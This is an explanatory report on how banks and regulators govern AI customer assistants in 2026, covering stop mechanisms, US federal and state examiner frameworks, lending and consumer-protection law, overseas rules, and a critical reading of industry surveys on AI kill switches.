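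Someone with authority to stop the assistant has to be on duty whenever it is running. Corporate Compliance Insights argues that this authority must exist before an incident, because a model can repeat one fault across thousands of decisions before anyone notices. Suppose an assistant gives 100,000 answers a day, spread evenly, and 1% of them state the same wrong fee. If staff find the error at 6 p.m. on Friday and the only person who may stop the assistant returns at 8 a.m. on Monday, it will give about 2,600 more wrong answers in between.

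A full shutdown is often the wrong response, though. The bank could block only the questions about early repayment and send them to staff. Turning off an assistant that also freezes stolen cards could harm more customers than the wrong fee does, unless the telephone lines can take the extra calls. The bank can find out whether they can only by practising a shutdown.

Many banks buy the model or the whole assistant from a supplier, so some of this work depends on the contract. The contract should require the supplier to give notice before changing the model, report incidents, and let the bank run its own tests. Notice matters because outsiders can seldom confirm a change themselves, as Chauvin and colleagues found. Federal agencies are revising their guidance on suppliers, and in November 2026 they extended the comment period (Federal Reserve, *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party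 risk management guidance*, 2026).

Independent review means that people who did not build the assistant, and whose bonuses do not depend on its launch, check it and can refuse approval. They should test it themselves, because a reviewer who only confirms that the owner has signed every form could approve an assistant that quotes every customer the wrong fee. The bank's logs and inventory record what people decided and what the system did, but they don't establish that the answers were right.

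Banks can draw on an existing framework for these arrangements. In early 2026 the US Treasury announced a risk framework written by a partnership of government bodies and the financial industry, as Cooley's *US Treasury Releases New AI Risk Management Resources for Financial Institutions* explains. It has 230 control objectives. Many of them assign an owner and specify the evidence an auditor should be able to see, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). Counting the objectives a bank has met would be a poor measure of safety, because an untested stop mechanism could matter more than dozens of completed policies.

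### Federal guidance in 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. Model risk is the risk of loss or harm from a model that is wrong or that a bank misuses. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. The guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions) because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

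Under this definition, the guidance covers only some parts of the mortgage assistant. It covers a statistical model that scores credit risk, but not the language model that writes the answers or an LLM judge that grades them. It doesn't cover a fixed payment limit either, because it excludes simple rules that have no statistical or economic theory behind them. It probably does cover a trained filter that scores answers without writing any text, so it could apply to one of a bank's guardrails but not to the model being guarded.

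Even where the guidance applies, it has little force. The OCC expects it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and says ignoring it will not lead to supervisory criticism. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that banks are still obliged to address the risks of generative AI, even without guidance on it. In June, unnamed sources told The Daily Record (2026) that AI comes up in every bank examination, but that regulators were still trying to understand how banks use it.

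The agencies also promised a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, "in the near future". The request may not have appeared by early November, since two news accounts of the OCC's next document on the subject do not mention it.

That document is the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for the agency's bank examiners, issued on 4 November as Bulletin 2026-54. An executive order published on 2 October 2026 introduced "super intelligence" as the government's name for what federal law had called artificial intelligence, together with its "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities", so the term covers even a simple chatbot. The OCC says it prepared the framework with the help of such tools and that a person reviewed, edited and approved the result.

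The framework has sixteen components, grouped into six pillars. Some components, such as cybersecurity, belong to more than one. The last column of this table gives invented examples of evidence that an examiner could request for the mortgage assistant:

| Pillar | What it covers | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system is allowed to do | The list of permitted questions and data |
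| Risk | Consequences of a wrong output or action | An estimate of what a wrong payoff figure costs a customer |
| Control | Ways to prevent unauthorised or unsafe actions | Miss and false-block rates of the fee checker |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable | The owner's name and recent error reports |
| Resilience | Detecting, containing and recovering from failures | The record of a drill in which staff turned it off |
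| Assurance | Evidence that the controls still work | Repeated test results and an independent audit |

Controls can become stricter as the consequences of a failure increase, however simple or advanced the technology is. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write internal drafts. This is a sensible way to set priorities, because a filter with a 5% miss rate could be good enough for the drafts but far too weak for the payments.

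Consequences can also depend on how many outputs a system produces. Morrison Foerster lists this number, the system's autonomy and whether a mistake can be undone among the factors that may determine how closely people supervise the system.

The framework distinguishes a human in the loop, who approves an output before anyone uses it, from a human on the loop, who monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to step in. Practical ability is harder to ensure, because at 100,000 answers a day the assistant produces more than one a second. A person on the loop can watch alarms and samples but can't read all the answers as they go out.

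The OCC's framework does not bind banks. Examiners may use it, but the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Banks also don't have to treat AI as a separate type of risk. They can treat a false answer as a compliance risk and a mistaken payment as an operational risk, as they would if an employee had made the error. The framework may still have more influence than its legal status suggests, because banks typically follow such guidance closely, according to Schroeder's *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (2026).

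### The state examiners' playbook

State regulators had acted first. On 16 September the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, their umbrella group, published its own AI framework for examiners. Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that the framework contains questions to ask, documents to request and levels of risk. The framework also covers generative AI, which the federal model-risk guidance omits, according to PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026).

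State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, though not necessarily 79% of bank customers, because several of the largest banks have national charters and are supervised by the OCC. Perhaps more important for consumer finance, the playbook also covers state-licensed financial companies that are not banks, according to the group's announcement, carried by Targeted News Service. These companies include many mortgage lenders and lending apps, which OCC examiners do not inspect. By November the states were making AI part of routine supervision and giving firms clearer expectations for documenting their use of it, according to PYMNTS's *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (2026).

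### Laws on unfair lending

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits US lenders from discriminating against applicants because of race, sex, religion, national origin and several other characteristics. A lender whose model charged applicants more for having a typically Black name would be treating them differently by race, and buying the model from a supplier would not excuse it. Paired audits test for this kind of difference.

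The law is less settled on disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral rule harms one group more than another without a good enough business reason. For example, a model might give lower scores to applicants who have moved house often. The rule applies equally to everyone, but it could have a disparate impact if one group moves more often and moving predicts little about repayment.

For decades federal regulators held that the Act covers such cases. In April 2025, however, an executive order told agencies to avoid disparate-impact liability as far as the law allows, and in July the OCC told its examiners to stop looking for disparate impact. In November the CFPB proposed to state in Regulation B, which implements the Act, that the Act does not recognise such claims. A lender should therefore check which version of Regulation B was in force on the date of each decision.

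Mortgage lenders have a further reason to measure gaps between groups, because borrowers can sue them for disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act. The US Supreme Court accepted such claims in 2015, and an executive order can't overturn that ruling. Lenders therefore still face legal risk when a federal agency decides not to examine for disparate impact. Some states also prohibit disparate impact under their own laws.

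Regulation B also requires a lender to give specific reasons when it refuses credit. In the audit by Agarwal and colleagues, Mistral often gave "Other" as the reason. A lender that sent applicants only that word would break this rule, even if the denial was fair.

### Laws on false answers and wrong payments

Federal law prohibits deceptive practices in consumer finance. A statement is generally deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to their decision, even if the firm didn't intend to mislead. If an AI assistant tells a customer that early repayment will cost $4,000 when the true fee is $2,000, the error matters because it may lead the customer to keep an expensive loan. A small-print warning that AI can make mistakes may not be enough to correct such a specific figure.

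Under this standard, a regulator is more likely to act on a pattern of errors, or on a bank that knew about an error and left the assistant running, than on a single error the bank didn't know about. This gives banks a reason not to test, since testing creates a record of the errors they knew about. But a bank that doesn't test leaves customers to find the errors and has little to show an examiner who asks how it checks the assistant.

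Federal rules on electronic payments count it as an error if the bank's assistant sends $800 when the customer asked for $500. After the customer reports it, the bank generally has 10 business days to investigate, or up to 45 days if it provisionally returns the money. The rules, drafted without AI agents in mind, are harder to apply when a customer's own agent has permission to pay a $150 bill and pays $1,500. They define an unauthorised transfer as one made by a person without authority, and usually exclude cases in which the customer gave that person the means to use the account.

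Using AI does not change any of these obligations, as Morrison Foerster notes in its summary of the OCC framework, but it can make a breach harder to detect or explain.

### Singapore, the European Union and the United Kingdom

The Association of Banks in Singapore's handbook gives advice on filters and human review, and is closer to an engineering manual than the OCC's framework is. It comes from the industry and is not law. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's financial regulator, proposed its own guidelines in November 2025. They would have boards oversee the use of AI, and firms keep an inventory and rate each use by its impact, complexity and how much the firm relies on it.

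The EU's AI Act is binding and classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. High-risk systems need risk management, suitable data, logs and human oversight, and the Act specifically mentions automation bias. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, which could last until December 2027 for credit assessment.

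An assistant that only explains mortgage fees would not normally count as high-risk under the Act. Customers must still be able to tell that they are dealing with a machine.

EU data protection law also limits decisions made entirely by computer. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies on it heavily. A bank therefore can't be sure of avoiding these limits by having staff approve whatever the score suggests.

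The UK has relied on its existing rules. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) said in 2025 that it did not plan extra regulations for AI. Its Consumer Duty requires firms to aim for good outcomes for retail customers and to monitor whether they achieve them. The duty applies to an AI assistant's answers as well as to leaflets. A separate regime makes named senior managers personally accountable for parts of a firm. In January 2026 a committee of MPs criticised the authorities for a "wait-and-see" approach and asked the FCA to explain how these rules apply to AI.

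Unlike the US framework, the Consumer Duty requires a UK bank to look at what happened to its customers, so a complete inventory and a signed policy would not be enough if the assistant kept quoting the wrong fee. But the FCA still has to find out about the error, and it faces the same shortage of complaints as any other regulator.

### What bank staff report

The widely repeated claim that 72% of banks lack "kill switches" for AI models and failure reporting is wrong. It comes from an American Banker headline (Crosman (2026), in *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*). The figure is from Wolters Kluwer's *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026), an April 2026 survey of 230 US banking professionals. Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software and services, asked them, "In which area of AI incident response is your institution least prepared?" The answers don't show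 how many banks lack either control, because respondents were asked only where their bank was least prepared.

Respondents had to choose their weakest of four areas, and 37.83% chose reporting AI failures to regulators while 34.35% chose kill-switch protocols. The rest chose compensating customers or preparing for attacks. A bank with a well-tested stop mechanism could still have chosen kill-switch protocols if it was even better prepared in the other three areas, and a bank with no preparation at all could choose only one. The share of banks that can't stop a model might therefore be higher or lower than 34%.

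Wolters Kluwer (2026) contributed to the error: its press release said that 34.35% of respondents reported that kill-switch protocols "aren't in place". Corporate Compliance Insights correctly reported the result as the two areas in which respondents felt least prepared. The survey also counted individuals, several of whom could have worked for the same bank.

Other results from the survey need similar care:

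| Question | Most common answer | Second |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest challenge to expanding AI safely | Model governance and validation, 36.09% | Data quality and privacy, 25.65% |
| Where AI most risks harming customers or breaking rules | Collections and recovery, 35.22% | Credit risk and underwriting, 25.22% |
| Hardest risk to manage with AI suppliers | Monitoring and drift, 34.82% | Transparency about the model, 27.23% |
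| Greatest human risk | Automation bias, 34.21% | Misaligned incentives, 27.19% |
| Most urgent control to strengthen | Fairness and bias, 28.63% | Continuous monitoring, 26.87% |

The gap between the two most urgent controls is about four people, so it could easily be chance, though Wolters Kluwer describes the lead for fairness as a meaningful shift. Respondents worried more about AI that contacts people who are behind on their debts than about AI that helps decide on loans, but most of the bias research described here covers lending. A borrower in arrears may never learn that someone else got a better settlement offer, whereas a refused loan applicant gets a letter with reasons.

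When the survey asked where agentic AI was riskiest without enough human control, 12.61% said they had not deployed any. The other respondents may have been giving an opinion about risk without using agentic AI themselves, so this result does not establish Wolters Kluwer's inference that the vast majority of banks are deploying it or planning to. In the company's own survey of 148 financial institutions, published in February 2026, only 31.8% had any AI or machine learning in production (Wolters Kluwer (2026)), and only 12.2% described their strategy as "well-defined and resourced".

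Two surveys by consultancies both suggest that banks' governance is weak. Grant Thornton's *Banking insights* (2026) reports that only 18% of banking executives were sure they could pass an independent audit of their AI controls. This measures confidence, and an executive whose auditors have just found faults may be less confident than one who has never had an audit. Deloitte's *Banking on trust* rates banks' governance on 41 indicators, using answers from 135 senior leaders. Both firms advise banks on governance, so they have a commercial reason to find that banks need help.

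Official surveys have less of this conflict. The Bank of England and the FCA surveyed 118 UK financial firms in 2024 and found that 75% were already using some form of AI. Foundation models, which include large language models, made up 17% of the uses. Only 2% of uses involved decisions made entirely without people. Of the firms surveyed, 46% said they only partly understood the AI they used, often because it came from a supplier. These figures are now two years old, and the assistants have changed a great deal since.

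The report by Bagattini and colleagues, a joint project of the EU's markets regulator ESMA and the Alan Turing Institute, is less useful for estimating how common a practice is among firms. It had only 20 respondents, so one more positive answer would have raised the share using language models with the public from 15% to 20%.

These surveys record what people believe about their employers or are willing to report. To learn whether a stop mechanism works, a surveyor could ask when staff last used it in a drill, how long it took, and whether the system sent any answers afterwards. A bank could still give a false reply, but an examiner could check it against the log.

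### The dispute over binding duties

Supporters of federal discretion argue that technology is changing too fast for fixed rules. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, wants lighter regulation for low-risk uses of AI, according to Campbell (2026), in *Bowman*. The OCC plans to update its framework regularly, which is much easier with a guide for examiners than with a law. Former Philadelphia Fed president Patrick Harker argues that examiners already have some of the tools they need to keep AI systems safe (Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*).

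Federal agencies spent the year putting agentic AI outside their guidance, but a group of state attorneys general wants Congress to move in the opposite direction (Pape 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*). An opinion article in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, criticizes the April guidance for leaving bankers to sort out many concerns about AI themselves. The article cites a 978% rise in US lawsuits related to generative AI between 2021 and 2025. That figure is weak evidence about banks, because it covers lawsuits of all kinds and starts before ChatGPT existed.

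Discretion works only if examiners can press a bank to fix what they find. Recent federal policies have made it harder for them to issue formal criticism and escalate it. The senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to scrap these policies because of the growing risks from AI, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. If an examiner finds that nobody at a bank can stop its assistant at weekends, but can't issue a criticism until customers have lost money, the examiner will have found the problem without being able to press the bank to fix it in time.

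The argument about speed is strongest for technical methods. A 2024 law requiring a particular hallucination detector would already look dated, and a rule that people must approve every output could lead staff to approve thousands without reading them. The argument is much weaker for duties such as naming an owner, keeping a log, maintaining the ability to stop the system and reporting serious failures. A bank would need these whichever model it used, and Congress or a regulator could require them without choosing a technology.

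Binding duties have drawbacks too. A small bank that uses AI only to draft internal emails would gain little from an annual independent review, and might give up a useful tool to avoid paying for one. A law could limit this problem by applying only to assistants that deal with customers or can change an account. Companies may also do only the minimum a rule requires, such as installing a stop button without testing whether it shuts down the whole service.

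Outsiders can't easily tell which approach protects customers better, because the findings of US bank examinations are confidential. If some states made these duties binding and others did not, researchers could compare the two by sending the same test customers to lenders in both groups of states and counting the incorrect fees.
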